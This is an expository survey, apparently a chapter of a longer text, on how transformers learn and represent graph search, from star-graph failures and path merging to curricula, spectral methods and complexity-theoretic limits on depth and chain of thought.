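Nagarajan and three other researchers later studied a version of the task in which the model stores the star in its weights instead of reading it in the prompt. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, a transformer memorizes the edges of one enormous star and learns the paths to some of its end nodes. The prompt then names a different end node, and the model must write the path to it from the centre, although it has only seen the edges of that path one at a time.

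The model succeeded with paths of 6 to 10 hops. Even when the researchers trained it on only the first node of 75 percent of the paths, it predicted the first node of the others with up to 100 percent accuracy, on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. By the argument about the original star, this should have been extremely hard, because the model had no shorter, easier paths to learn from and the test paths shared no edges with the training paths.

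The argument assumes that a model stores edges as separate associations, as in a lookup table. If Φ(u) is the vector for node u, the score for moving from u to v is then

f(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v),

where W records which nodes share an edge and the vectors themselves are arbitrary. To trace an end node back to the centre, the model would have to apply this lookup once for each hop. In what the researchers call geometric memory, the score is in its simplest form

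f(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ Φ(v),

and the vectors themselves reflect the shape of the graph. If the small star were in the weights, the vectors for 8, 2 and 7 would point in similar directions, and those for 5, 10 and 6 in another. The model could then choose the first step towards 7 by comparing 7 with 8, 5 and 9 and taking the closest. This is one comparison, however long the arm is, and resembles the inner-product rule that reproduced a model's choices in the path-stitching experiments.

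The trained models did have vectors like this. The vector for an end node was closer to the vector for the first node on its own arm than to those for the first nodes on other arms. This was true even when the models were trained only on single edges, so developing this arrangement didn't require training on paths.

The researchers tested several possible reasons why the models learned a geometric arrangement instead of a lookup table, and ruled them out. The models were able to store a lookup table, since they learned one when the researchers froze the node vectors. A lookup table also wasn't harder to find, since on very small graphs it took two training steps, compared with about 100 for the geometric arrangement. And it isn't much larger. For a sparse graph such as a star, it needs at most about twice as much information.

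A simplified model offers part of an explanation. Let A be the graph's adjacency matrix, with edges counted in both directions. It can be written as

A = Σᵢ λᵢ eᵢ eᵢᵀ, so that Aᵏ = Σᵢ λᵢᵏ eᵢ eᵢᵀ,

where the eᵢ are its eigenvectors, which are patterns across all the nodes, and the λᵢ are their strengths. The entries of Aᵏ count the routes of k steps between nodes. If one pattern is twice as strong as another in A, it is 1,024 times as strong after ten steps, so the strongest patterns carry most of the information about distant connections. The simplified model consists of little more than the node vectors, and training on single edges leaves it with only a few of these large-scale patterns. But it can't store an ordinary lookup table, so it doesn't explain why a transformer, which can, prefers the geometric arrangement. That question remains open.

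Geometric memory also has limits that don't show up on the star. The star has no relation labels, so knowing which nodes are close is enough. In a knowledge graph, closeness alone can't distinguish someone's mother from their father. The result is therefore compatible with the failures on two-hop questions about invented people. The researchers also warn that geometric memory may create false associations. These could be related to path compression, in which models turned a chain of several edges into a direct link.

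### What the star implies for large language models

GPT-2 Large failed in the original experiment despite having been pretrained on ordinary text, so such pretraining doesn't automatically prevent the failure. But GPT-2 Large is tiny by current standards. Bachmann and Nagarajan tested nothing as large as Llama 2 and say it is unclear whether the problem affects everyday text. They suggest, but did not test, that it might affect stories, because an author has to plan a backstory before writing the conflict that the backstory will later resolve. A model could learn to predict the resolution from the preceding text without learning to plan it.

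Frydenlund considers their conjecture unfounded or at least very limited, because such small changes make the star learnable. Ordinary text contains problems of many lengths, and its words have meanings, both of which should help a model learn in stages. Training on whole documents also resembles the method Trainin and colleagues used to get next-token models to learn the task. Their result suggests that next-token training can teach lookahead but may need a great many examples.

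Success on star graphs has so far not reliably predicted performance on real tasks. Zuhri and colleagues used several of the methods from their star comparison to pretrain models with 7 billion parameters, then trained the models further on mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, token-order prediction scored 55.6 percent and next-token training 53.5 percent. On MATH, a harder set, next-token training scored 21.7 percent and token-order prediction 20.4 percent. Four-token prediction, which had solved three of the four stars, scored below next-token training on both. Trainin and colleagues found that full-scale diffusion models did better than next-token models on Sudoku and a number puzzle, but the models' training differed too much to attribute the improvement to diffusion.

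The failure also occurs when the model has to choose an arm without writing anything first. A reasoning model can first use its chain of thought to trace the correct arm backwards or try the arms one by one. When a model has to choose immediately, the size of the graph may be a more lasting obstacle than the training objective. All of Frydenlund's modifications stopped working as he added arms or made them longer, and Saparov and colleagues found a similar limit on more varied graphs.

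## The search algorithms that transformers learn, and where learning stops

Next-token training often fails on star-shaped graphs because the model doesn't learn to trace an arm back from the goal. The same kind of training can teach a small transformer to trace a path back from the goal in a tree. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained such a model and worked out what each layer contributes.

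### Climbing a tree from the goal

The trees have 16 nodes, and no node has more than two children. Each prompt lists the edges, then the goal, then the root. The goal is always a leaf (a node without children). The model writes the path from the root to the goal, choosing each node in one forward pass. It has only six layers, with one attention head each. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the full path correctly for 99.7 percent of 15,000 new ones. These trees contain paths of many lengths, unlike the original star graphs, so the model may have learned to trace short paths up from the goal before long ones.

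Suppose the model is at node 1 of a smaller tree and the goal is node 7:

```
1 → 2 → 4 → 7
        4 → 8
1 → 3 → 5
    3 → 6
```

For every edge, the first layer copies the label of the first node to the position of the second, so the position of 7 in "4 → 7" holds both labels. It also copies the goal to the last position in the text, where the model will produce its answer. In each later layer, the attention head finds the edge that ends at the most recently added node and copies that edge's first node to the last position.

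| Layer | Edge found | Path stored at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 7 |
| 2 | 4 → 7 | 4 → 7 |
| 3 | 2 → 4 | 2 → 4 → 7 |
| 4 | 1 → 2 | 1 → 2 → 4 → 7 |

The climb has now reached the current node, so the next step is to node 2. The climb never enters the branch through node 3, because each node in a tree has only one parent. Brinkmann and colleagues call this procedure backward chaining. A model with L layers can climb L − 1 edges this way, so their six-layer model can climb five.

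The model can also handle some longer paths, because it climbs from several nodes at once. Suppose the tree continued from 7 through 9 and 10 to a goal at 11, six edges below the root. Some positions in the prompt hold nothing that the model still needs, such as those of the commas, and it uses them as extra memory. The first layer copies a node to each of these register tokens, and the next layers climb from there as well. After four layers, the model might have stored these two stretches:

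```
Last position:    7 → 9 → 10 → 11
Register token:   1 → 2 → 4 → 7
```

Both contain node 7, so a later layer can join them by copying the register's stretch to the last position. A register's starting node depends mainly on the register's position. For example, the register at position 36 usually starts from the node labelled 6, wherever that node is in the tree. The starting node can't depend on the goal, which comes later in the prompt, so it is partly luck whether the registers contain the stretch that a problem needs.

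The last two layers add an informed guess by favouring children of the current node that have children of their own. They use every edge except those that leave the current node. Each edge they use lowers the score of the node it leads to and raises the score of the node it comes from. For most nodes inside the tree, the two effects roughly cancel out. The edge leading to a child of the current node is excluded, so the child's score isn't lowered, and it rises if the child has children. The guess is often right on long paths, which have fewer branches in trees of this size.

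Brinkmann and colleagues tested each part of this account. They first trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict information from the model's internal vectors. A probe at the position of an edge's second node could hardly identify the edge before the first layer (an F1 score of 0.11), but identified it perfectly after that layer.

A probe can't show that the model uses the information, so they also swapped parts of the computation. If the account is right, the head in layer *l* contributes only the node that is *l* − 1 edges above the goal. Its output should then be interchangeable with its output for any other tree that has the same node in that place. They made this swap and measured how much of the model's performance survived:

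(loss after the swap − loss from guessing) / (normal loss − loss from guessing).

For paths of up to five edges, the result was close to 100 percent. For longer paths, swaps in the first four layers still did little harm, but swaps in the last two led to confident wrong answers. This fits the account, since the last two layers have to join stretches and make the guess when paths are longer. Replacing the contents of the registers with those from another tree changed nothing for goals up to four edges away and almost nothing at five, but made the model's predictions much worse for goals farther away.

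The analysis covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, although training used shuffled lists. The model also had different tokens for the same node depending on whether it began or ended an edge, which ordinary text doesn't provide.

### Doubling the distance at every layer

In most graphs, a node can have several parents, so a search from the goal can branch too. Saparov and colleagues trained transformers on directed acyclic graphs of this kind to choose the next node on any path from a start to a goal.

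The choice of training graphs was crucial. When the researchers placed edges at random, most problems had a lookahead of 1 or 2, and lookaheads above 6 were extremely rare, so they wrote a generator that makes every lookahead equally common. For a lookahead of L, it builds a chain of L edges from the start to the goal, then adds wrong branches of L or L + 1 edges. A model could still find shortcuts in such a graph, because the start is the only node without an incoming edge. To remove these shortcuts, the generator adds a chain that leads into the start and extra nodes that can have several edges in each direction.

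The table shows the accuracy of six-layer models on new graphs of up to 41 nodes, after training on 883 million examples. The star graphs varied in the number and length of their arms.

| Training graphs | Random graphs (%) | Lookahead 4 (%) | Lookahead 5 (%) | Lookahead 12 (%) | Lookahead 16 (%) | Lookahead 20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 99 | 93 | 26 | 40 | 50 | 49 |
| Stars | 65 | 99 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 100 |
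| Balanced, lookahead up to 12 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 49 |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 20 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 97 |

The model trained on random graphs was apparently guessing once the lookahead reached 5. Picking a branch at random would be correct about 23 percent of the time at a lookahead of 5, and 50 percent of the time at a lookahead of 20, where a graph of 41 nodes has room for only one wrong branch. Testing only on random graphs would not have revealed the guessing.

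To explain the successful models, Saparov and colleagues propose an algorithm called path merging. The position for each node v stores a set R(v) of nodes that are reachable from v. In each layer, attention picks a node u at the edge of this set and adds everything reachable from u:

R⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾(v) = R⁽ˡ⁾(v) ∪ R⁽ˡ⁾(u), where u is in R⁽ˡ⁾(v).

In a chain of nodes numbered 1 to 9, the first layer connects node 1 to 2 and node 2 to 3. The second layer joins these links to connect 1 to 3, and also connects 3 to 5. The third layer connects 1 to 5, and the fourth connects 1 to 9. The distance can double with each layer, so n layers can cover up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ steps. Six layers could cover 32 steps, whereas the backward climb covers five. The algorithm works equally well in reverse, using the set of nodes from which each node v can be reached. One trained model clearly searched backwards from the goal, while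 another searched in a mixture of both directions.

The researchers looked for this algorithm by changing individual attention weights and checking which changes affected the answer. They then identified the node labels or positions that each important weight depended on, and looked for an unbroken series of merges along the correct path. In the model trained on the full balanced set, they found such a series in at least 92 percent of problems at every lookahead, compared with at most 5 percent in an untrained model.

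Finding the merges along a path, however, doesn't prove that the model uses them to choose its answer. At a lookahead of 5, the test also found the merges in 88 percent of problems for the model trained on random graphs, though that model answered only 26 percent of such problems correctly.

The models also didn't fully use the doubling. In the model trained on the full balanced set, 69 to 86 percent of merges joined the largest sets available. Six layers were more than it needed, so training didn't push that share higher. This may explain why the model trained on lookaheads up to 12 did well at 13 and 14 but performed at chance by 17.

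### Failure on larger graphs

Training became much less reliable on larger graphs. For each maximum graph size, Saparov and colleagues trained 14 eight-layer models, each from different random starting weights. As the maximum rose towards 50 nodes, the share of models that learned the task within 236 million examples fell almost to zero.

Making the models bigger didn't help. Among models with 0.9 million to 60 million parameters, tested on graphs of up to 31 nodes, the larger ones reached a poor intermediate solution sooner, but size had no visible effect on how much further training they needed to find the correct one. Since a six-layer model can search a graph of 41 nodes once it has learned how, lack of capacity can't be the whole explanation. The obstacle seems to be finding the algorithm during training, although the experiments don't establish why this is so much harder on larger graphs.

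Written steps made the task easier. In one experiment, the model was given a graph and part of a depth-first search, and had to write the next node the search would visit. Three layers were enough for every graph size tested, which confirms that written steps reduce the depth a model needs. But larger graphs still took more training, and although larger models needed fewer examples, they used more computation in total.

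Another experiment split each search step into two parts. The model first chose a visited node that still had an unvisited child, then named one of its unvisited children. It did well on the first part but poorly on the second when the graph was large. Writing out the search therefore leaves some of the difficulty of a large graph, because the model must still pick the right edges out of a long list at every step.

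Backtracking over long distances was a separate problem. A model trained on ordinary search records was right 15 percent of the time when it had to backtrack 15 steps. Inserting meaningless tokens at random places in the records raised this to 87 percent, but it didn't make larger graphs easier to learn.

### A curriculum that raises the lookahead

Saparov and colleagues suggested that a curriculum might help. In October 2026, Huang and colleagues tested this on pretrained language models. Their prompts list rules in random order, such as "If someone is kfusau, then they are kacown", and the model has to give the next step of a proof without writing anything first.

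In stage k of the curriculum, the lookahead of each problem is a random number from 1 to

L_k = k · s,

where s is the step size. The number of invented words grows as well, to 2(L_k + 1). The model moves to the next stage when it gets 98 percent of the latest 800 training problems right. With a step size of 8, Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, reached 98 percent accuracy on new problems with lookaheads up to 256. The same model stayed at about 45 percent when it trained on the full range from the start. For maximum lookaheads between 96 and 128, both methods worked, but the curriculum needed between 20 and 56 percent less computation.

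The step size had to be moderate. The model got stuck at a lookahead of 128 with steps of 64, and at 192 with steps of 32. It didn't get stuck with steps of 1, but progress was slow. Growing the vocabulary also helped the model reach a lookahead of 128, compared with 96 for a fixed vocabulary and the same amount of computation.

The deepest problems in this experiment are very simple graphs. Each is a star with two arms of equal length, one correct and one wrong. GPT-2 Large had failed on much smaller stars of this kind, but it had no shorter problems to learn from first.

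Qwen3-0.6B has only 28 layers, so it can't be climbing 256 edges at one edge per layer. Path merging would need nine layers for that distance, but Huang and colleagues didn't examine which algorithm the model uses.

Adding branches slowed the curriculum considerably. With the same amount of computation, the model reached a lookahead of 128 when the deepest problems had two branches, 72 with three and 64 with four. The largest graphs at those points were similar in size, with 257, 217 and 257 nodes. This suggests that graph size limits learning at least as much as lookahead does, which agrees with the earlier experiments.

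### The limit of the curriculum

Progress also slowed as training continued. Pythia-1.4B, an older model with 1.4 billion parameters, spent 42 percent of its computation on the last five stages, which took it from a lookahead of 70 to 75. By then it had trained on 589 billion tokens. Huang and colleagues describe such curves with the formula

L = L_max · (1 − exp(−(C / C₀)ᵏ)),

where L is the lookahead reached after an amount of computation C. L_max is a ceiling that the curve approaches but never reaches, and C₀ and k (which is no longer the stage number) set its shape. For Qwen3-0.6B with a step size of 1, the fitted ceiling is 324. At 300,000 petaFLOPs (3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations), the formula gives a lookahead of 146, and the model had actually reached 145.

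| Model | Lookahead reached | Fitted ceiling | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 0.41 billion parameters | 46 | 51 | 49–57 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 75 | 82 | 78–83 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 133 | 235 | 175–315 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 244 | 324 | 304–404 |

The smallest Pythia model, with 160 million parameters, didn't get past a lookahead of 9. In this experiment, larger models of the same family learned to search further. Saparov and colleagues had not found this with much smaller models trained from scratch. Pretraining mattered even more. With the same computation, Qwen3-0.6B reached a lookahead of 244 from its pretrained weights and 35 from random ones. The pretrained model needed 1/117 as much computation to reach 35, and its fitted ceiling was 324 instead of 120.

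The ceiling is an extrapolation, and its reliability varies. When Huang and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 70 percent of the stages for Pythia-1.4B, it predicted the rest with an average error of 0.7, compared with 16 for a power law, which has no ceiling. For Pythia-2.8B, the model furthest from its supposed ceiling, a test on the training time per stage couldn't distinguish the two curves.

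The ceiling is also specific to one way of training. All four fits come from curricula with a step size of 1. With a step size of 8, Qwen3-0.6B reached 256 using about a sixth of the computation the slower curriculum used to reach 244. Huang and colleagues identify factors that raise the ceiling, but they don't identify a mechanism that would cause a ceiling.

To test whether the skill carries over to ordinary reasoning problems, they also trained Qwen3-1.7B on the curriculum up to a lookahead of 48, mixed with some general instruction data. It scored higher than the same model trained without a curriculum on 11 of 14 benchmarks, and eight of these differences were statistically significant. The largest difference was on ProofWriter, a set of questions about short lists of facts and rules, where the model scored 54.9 percent with the curriculum and 40.6 percent without it. But training on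 instruction data alone gave better results than the curriculum on six of the 14 benchmarks, and the original model did better on four. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the order of training than for training on artificial proofs at all.

### Rules with several conditions

All these problems use rules with a single condition, so every proof is a path. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) studies rules with up to three conditions. The model has to decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules.

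Depth here is the number of rounds of forward chaining needed to prove a statement. In each round, every rule whose conditions are all known adds its conclusion to the known facts. Suppose A and B are facts, and the rules are "if A and B, then C" and "if C, then D". The first round adds C and the second adds D, so D has a depth of 2. If a statement can't be proved, its depth is the number of rounds until nothing new follows.

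Random problems of this kind contain many statistical clues to the answer. In the original data, the number of times the statement in question occurred had a correlation of 0.43 with the answer. Vompa and Tammet reduced this correlation to 0.08 by adding pairs of almost identical problems with opposite answers. They also let the model attend to the whole problem in both directions and trained it to answer each problem twice, once immediately and once with written steps. An attention mask kept the two answers separate. In eight-layer models, this double training raised the accuracy of immediate answers by an average of 19 percentage points on problems with up to 30 statements and a depth of up to 6.

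As the researchers increased the number of layers from 8 to 128, the remaining gap between immediate answers and written steps closed for depths up to 6, the greatest in training, and for problems structured differently from the training problems. Written steps were still better at depths from 7 to 12. For path-finding, merging could in principle cover six steps with far fewer layers. But when rules have several conditions, joining two stretches of a proof isn't enough, because a later rule may also need a result from another part of the problem.

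The benefit of extra layers is compatible with the finding that bigger models were no better at learning to search. Saparov and colleagues mainly made their models wider, with longer vectors, while Vompa and Tammet added layers. When Vompa and Tammet instead widened the computation at each position, they found no consistent benefit.

They also used a probe to read from each statement's position whether that statement could be proved. The probe became more accurate as the number of layers grew, as one would expect if the model spreads forward chaining across its layers. They didn't test whether the model uses this information.

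### Comparing distances

A transformer can also find a path without following edges one by one or building sets of reachable nodes. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer models to write shortest paths in connected, undirected graphs of 3 to 10 nodes. The models wrote a shortest path for 99.4 percent of problems on graphs that weren't in their training data. One-layer models couldn't learn the task.

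After the first layer, the models had a vector for each edge, and edges close to each other in the graph had similar vectors. The arrangement resembled one from a branch of mathematics called spectral graph theory. It starts from the line graph, which has a node for every edge of the original graph and links two of these nodes if the original edges meet. The next step is to build a matrix with

M(i, i) = 1, and M(i, j) = −1 / √(dᵢ dⱼ) if i and j are linked,

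and zeros everywhere else, where dᵢ is the number of links at i. The eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest nonzero eigenvalues give each edge a few coordinates, and neighbouring edges tend to get similar ones.

A chain of five nodes is a simple example:

```
2 — 1 — 3 — 4 — 5
```

The first useful eigenvector gives the four edges, from left to right, the values 0.58, 0.41, −0.41 and −0.58. Suppose the task is to get from node 1 to node 5. The only edge at node 5 has the value −0.58. Of the two edges at node 1, the one to node 2 is 1.15 away from this value and the one to node 3 is 0.99 away, so the path goes to node 3. From there, the edge to node 4 is 0.17 away, and the last edge leads to node 5.

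Cohen and colleagues call this method Spectral Line Navigation. In the second layer of their models, some attention heads focused on the edges at the current node and others on the edges at the goal, the two groups that the method compares. The researchers also wrote the method as an ordinary program, which found the shortest path for 99.3 percent of the test problems. One eigenvector was enough for about 80 percent of the graphs. For the others, they used as many as each graph needed, so a version with a fixed number would presumably do worse.

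For a model with four heads, the distances between edge vectors had a correlation of 0.92 with the spectral distances. That figure comes from averages over 100 relabelled and reordered versions of each graph. The researchers didn't alter the vectors to see whether the path changed, so the evidence is weaker than for the backward climb. They did test the prediction that a model representing the whole matrix needs vectors with more entries than the graph has edges. A graph of ten nodes has up to 45 edges. Models with vectors of length 64 learned the task, while one with vectors of length 32 failed. A model with vectors of length 32 succeeded when the graphs had at most 25 edges and failed when they had up to 35.

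The method resembles the geometric memory that models developed for a giant star graph they had memorized, except that here the model computes the arrangement anew from each prompt. The method has no obvious limit on path length, but its vectors must grow with the number of edges, so large graphs would take a lot of memory and computation.

### Looking for textbook search in Llama

Researchers found all of these algorithms in small models trained only on graphs. In *How do LLMs Solve Multi-step Reasoning?*, Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) examined Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model, on a graph navigation task that normally requires several steps of search. They extracted the sequences of nodes that the model might be processing from layer to layer, and found no support in them for either breadth-first or depth-first search.

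Attention instead shifted gradually towards the correct path as the model processed the prompt. Across the layers, the vectors for the goal and a competing node moved steadily apart. Eberle and colleagues conclude that the model probably doesn't rely on an accurate map of the graph or search it step by step. But a comparison with breadth-first and depth-first search can't rule out path merging, which extends the sets for all nodes at once and so wouldn't visit them in either order.

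## How depth and written steps limit graph search

Path merging lets a transformer cover a long path in a few layers. It resembles pointer doubling, an old technique for following a chain with many processors at once. Take a chain with eight edges:

```
0 → 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 6 → 7 → 8
```

At the start, each node points to the next one. In every round, the algorithm replaces each node's pointer with the pointer of the node it points to. A pointer that has reached node 8 stays there.

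| Node | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 8 |

Going from node 0 to node 8 one edge at a time takes eight steps. Pointer doubling takes three rounds, because 2³ = 8, and a chain of a million edges would take only 20. Pointer doubling requires extra work, however, because every round updates the pointers of all the nodes even if the question concerns only node 0.

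One transformer layer can carry out a round of parallel computation because attention can bring information from any position to any other. Many graph neural networks pass information only along the graph's edges. According to *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), this is why they need far more layers than transformers to determine whether a graph is connected.

### From a chain to any graph

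In most graphs a node can have several successors, so one pointer per node isn't enough. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, use a table with an entry for every pair of nodes. The entry B_ℓ(i, j) is true if there is a path of at most 2^ℓ edges from i to j. Each round computes

B_{ℓ+1}(i, j) = true if B_ℓ(i, k) and B_ℓ(k, j) are both true for some node k.

On the chain above, B₃(0, 8) is true because B₂(0, 4) and B₂(4, 8) are both true. In a graph of n nodes, a path that repeats no node has at most n − 1 edges, so about log₂ n rounds are enough to determine reachability for every pair of nodes.

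Their transformer has one position for each pair (i, j) and another for each triple (i, k, j). A round takes two layers. The first combines two table entries at every triple, and the second checks whether any triple for a given pair succeeded. Another 18 layers prepare the table and read out the answer, so the number of layers is

18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 32 layers can therefore handle 128 nodes, and one with 80 layers can handle 2.1 billion. Merrill and Sabharwal call the second limit practically unbounded, but that is true only of the depth. The n³ positions for triples amount to 2.1 million for 128 nodes and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion, so a real model would run out of memory long before it ran out of layers.

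### Retrieval, parallelizable and search tasks

Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms*, sort graph tasks by the depth and width a transformer needs to solve them. Width is the length of the vector at each position. In the table, N is the total number of nodes and edges, ε is any small positive number, and the entries are growth rates that omit constant factors.

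| Class | Examples | Sufficient depth | Sufficient width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Counting nodes or edges, checking whether an edge exists | 1 | log N |
| Parallelizable | Connectivity in an undirected graph, finding a cycle | log N | N^ε |
| Search | Shortest paths, reachability in a directed graph | log N | N^(1/2 + ε) |

Some parallelizable tasks also need blank filler tokens at the end of the prompt. A problem's class can depend on whether the edges have a direction. Checking whether node 6 is reachable from node 5 in the six-node graph is a search task, but it would be parallelizable if the edges had no direction.

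The constructions for the last two classes come from the theory of massively parallel computation, which studies many machines with little memory that work on their own data and exchange messages in rounds. Sanford and colleagues prove that a transformer can simulate any such algorithm with a depth proportional to the number of rounds, so an algorithm that takes few rounds gives a shallow transformer. Some tasks need even less depth. For example, a transformer with enough blank tokens can count the triangles in a graph with a depth that grows only as log log N.

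They also prove that a single layer can solve connectivity, cycle detection or shortest paths only if its width times its number of attention heads grows almost in proportion to N. For parallelizable tasks, they show that logarithmic depth is necessary as well as sufficient when the width is small, but this proof rests on a conjecture. They found no such minimum depth for search tasks, and they left open whether blank tokens could replace the extra width. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction appears to show that blank tokens can, at least when the prompt lists every pair of nodes, because it handles directed graphs with a fixed width and n³ blank tokens.

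### The unproved assumptions

Claims that a fixed-depth transformer can't solve connectivity depend on comparing classes of problems. With limited-precision numbers, such a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC0. These are the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of gates, where each gate can count its inputs and compare the total with a threshold. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a wider transformer is still limited to TC0 if its width grows only polynomially.

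Four larger classes matter here. NC1 contains the problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve with gates that have two inputs. L contains those that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, and NL is the same but lets the computer guess. P contains everything a computer can solve in polynomial time. Each class includes the one before it:

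TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P.

Connectivity in undirected graphs is among the hardest problems in L, and reachability in directed graphs is among the hardest in NL. If a fixed-depth transformer could solve undirected connectivity for graphs of every size, all of L would be in TC0. Complexity theorists believe that L is larger than TC0, but they haven't proved it. The weaker assumption that NL is larger than TC0 is enough to rule out a fixed-depth transformer that solves directed reachability for graphs of every size.

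The argument that depth must grow logarithmically relies on the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture, which is about telling a single cycle of n nodes from two cycles of n/2 nodes. Every node has the same surroundings in both cases, so a machine with access to only a small part of the graph cannot distinguish them. The conjecture is that when each machine has much less than n memory, the number of rounds needed grows at least as fast as log n.

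Such assumptions needed rechecking after autumn 2026, when AI systems settled many old questions in complexity theory. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, describes OpenAI's release on 6 October of 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. One manuscript proves that random choices don't let a computer with logarithmic memory solve more problems, but that result doesn't separate L from TC0. Later that month, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. Many claims that problems are hard depend on this hypothesis, but none of the bounds in this section do. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved that the classes VP and VNP differ. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that this result concerns circuits made of additions and multiplications, so it doesn't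 settle the question about threshold circuits either.

The assumption about TC0 therefore appears to remain unproved. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online list of open problems, described even the separation of TC0 from NC1 as open on 10 August 2026. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of the theoretical results in the October release, includes no such separation. A proof that P and NP differ wouldn't provide one, because TC0 and L both lie inside P. *Parallel Edge Ranking of Trees* (2026), from October, calls the cycle conjecture "widely believed". *Improved Massively Parallel Shortest Path Computation* (2026), from the same month, treats it as a barrier that algorithms can get around if they also receive geometric information, such as each node's coordinates.

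If either assumption is false, some shallow design might work on graphs of every size, but existing models wouldn't necessarily contain it. Even if both are true, a fixed-depth model can still solve every graph up to some size, as the 32-layer example shows.

Even logarithmic depth is probably not enough for reasoning with rules that have several conditions, such as "if A and B, then C". Deciding what follows from such rules is one of the hardest problems in P. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer of logarithmic depth can't solve such problems unless every problem in P has a very fast parallel algorithm, which most theorists doubt. Consistent with this, Vompa and Tammet's models had trouble with deep proofs of this kind when they couldn't write out the steps.

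### What written steps add

A transformer can also compensate for its fixed depth by writing intermediate steps, but it needs more than a few tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-depth transformer that writes on the order of log n tokens for an input of length n still solves only problems in TC0. Adding on the order of log n layers instead is enough to solve graph reachability. A layer updates every position at once, while a written token adds the result of a single choice.

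With a polynomial number of written tokens, a transformer can carry out any polynomial-time algorithm, including breadth-first search. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that more steps always allow a transformer to solve more problems. If CoT(r(n)) is the class of problems that transformers can solve with on the order of r(n) written steps, then

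CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε))

for any ε above zero and any reasonable r(n) that is at least n. The symbol means that the second class contains everything in the first and something more. For example, n^2.02 steps solve some problem that n² steps can't. The theorem needs no unproved assumption.

Earlier results, which rely on a rough comparison between transformers and ordinary computers, show that t⁹ steps solve problems that t steps can't. Le and colleagues narrow this gap to r versus r^(1+ε) steps by padding the input with meaningless symbols. Suppose that r^(1+ε) steps solved nothing more than r steps. Padding makes the input longer, so a larger step budget would be small enough relative to it for the same equality to apply, and r^(1+2ε) steps would solve nothing more than r^(1+ε). Repeating the argument would extend the equality until it contradicted the known gap. The theorem doesn't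 identify which problems need the extra steps, so it can't be used to work out how many tokens graph search takes.

### Depth-first search with two layers

Ma and Sojoudi study a written depth-first search, in which each new token names the next node to visit. Its simplest step is to find the one edge that leaves the current node. They prove that a single layer must be very wide to do even this.

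In the six-node graph, the prompt gives the edge from 3 to 6 as the token 3 followed by the token 6. Before the first layer, the vector for 6 contains nothing about the 3 in front of it. If the search is at node 3, a single layer of attention therefore can't pick out the 6 because it follows a 3. The final position has to receive enough information about all the edges to do the matching itself. In the formula

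H · d · p ≥ c · M,

H is the number of heads, d the length of the vectors, p the number of bits per stored value, M the number of edges and c a constant. A dense graph of N nodes has on the order of N² edges, so the product must grow as N². The proof counts the bits that must reach the final position and needs no unproved assumption.

With two layers, the product only has to grow as N log N. For 1,000 nodes, ignoring constants, this is a fall from a million to about 10,000. The first layer copies each token to the position after it, so the position of 6 also holds the 3. The second layer has two heads:

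- The forward head adds c₁ to the score of every node that the current node has an edge to, and subtracts c₁ for every appearance of a node in the written record.
- The backtracking head looks at the moves into and out of the current node. It adds c₂, which is smaller than c₁, to the node that each arrival came from, and subtracts c₂ from the node that each departure went to.

The model sets negative scores from either head to zero, adds the two heads' scores for each node and picks the node with the highest total. Suppose c₁ = 2 and c₂ = 1, and the record so far is 5, 4, 1, 4. The forward head gives node 1 a score of 0 because the search has already visited it. The backtracking head also gives it 0, because the departure to node 1 and the return from it cancel out. Node 5 gets a score of 1 because the search first arrived at node 4 from there, so the search goes back to node 5. There, the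 unvisited node 3 gets a score of 2, the highest total, so the model picks it next.

Apart from the start node, a search of this kind moves forward into each node at most once and backtracks out of each at most once, so its record on n nodes has at most 2(n − 1) moves.

### Looking ahead with more layers

The two-layer model has no way to tell which unvisited child leads to the goal. For any number of layers k from 3 upwards, Ma and Sojoudi construct a transformer with a look-ahead horizon of

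L = 1 + 2^(k−3).

Before each move, the model checks whether any unvisited child is within L − 1 edges of the goal. If one is, the model moves to it. Otherwise, it continues the ordinary search.

| Layers | Horizon | Greatest distance from child to goal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 9 | 8 |
| 10 | 129 | 128 |

Three layers are enough to go straight from node 5 to node 3 in the six-node graph, since node 3 is one edge from the goal. Each further layer doubles the distance the model can check, as in pointer doubling. The vectors must get longer as the number of nodes grows, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal's construction keeps them the same length but uses many more positions.

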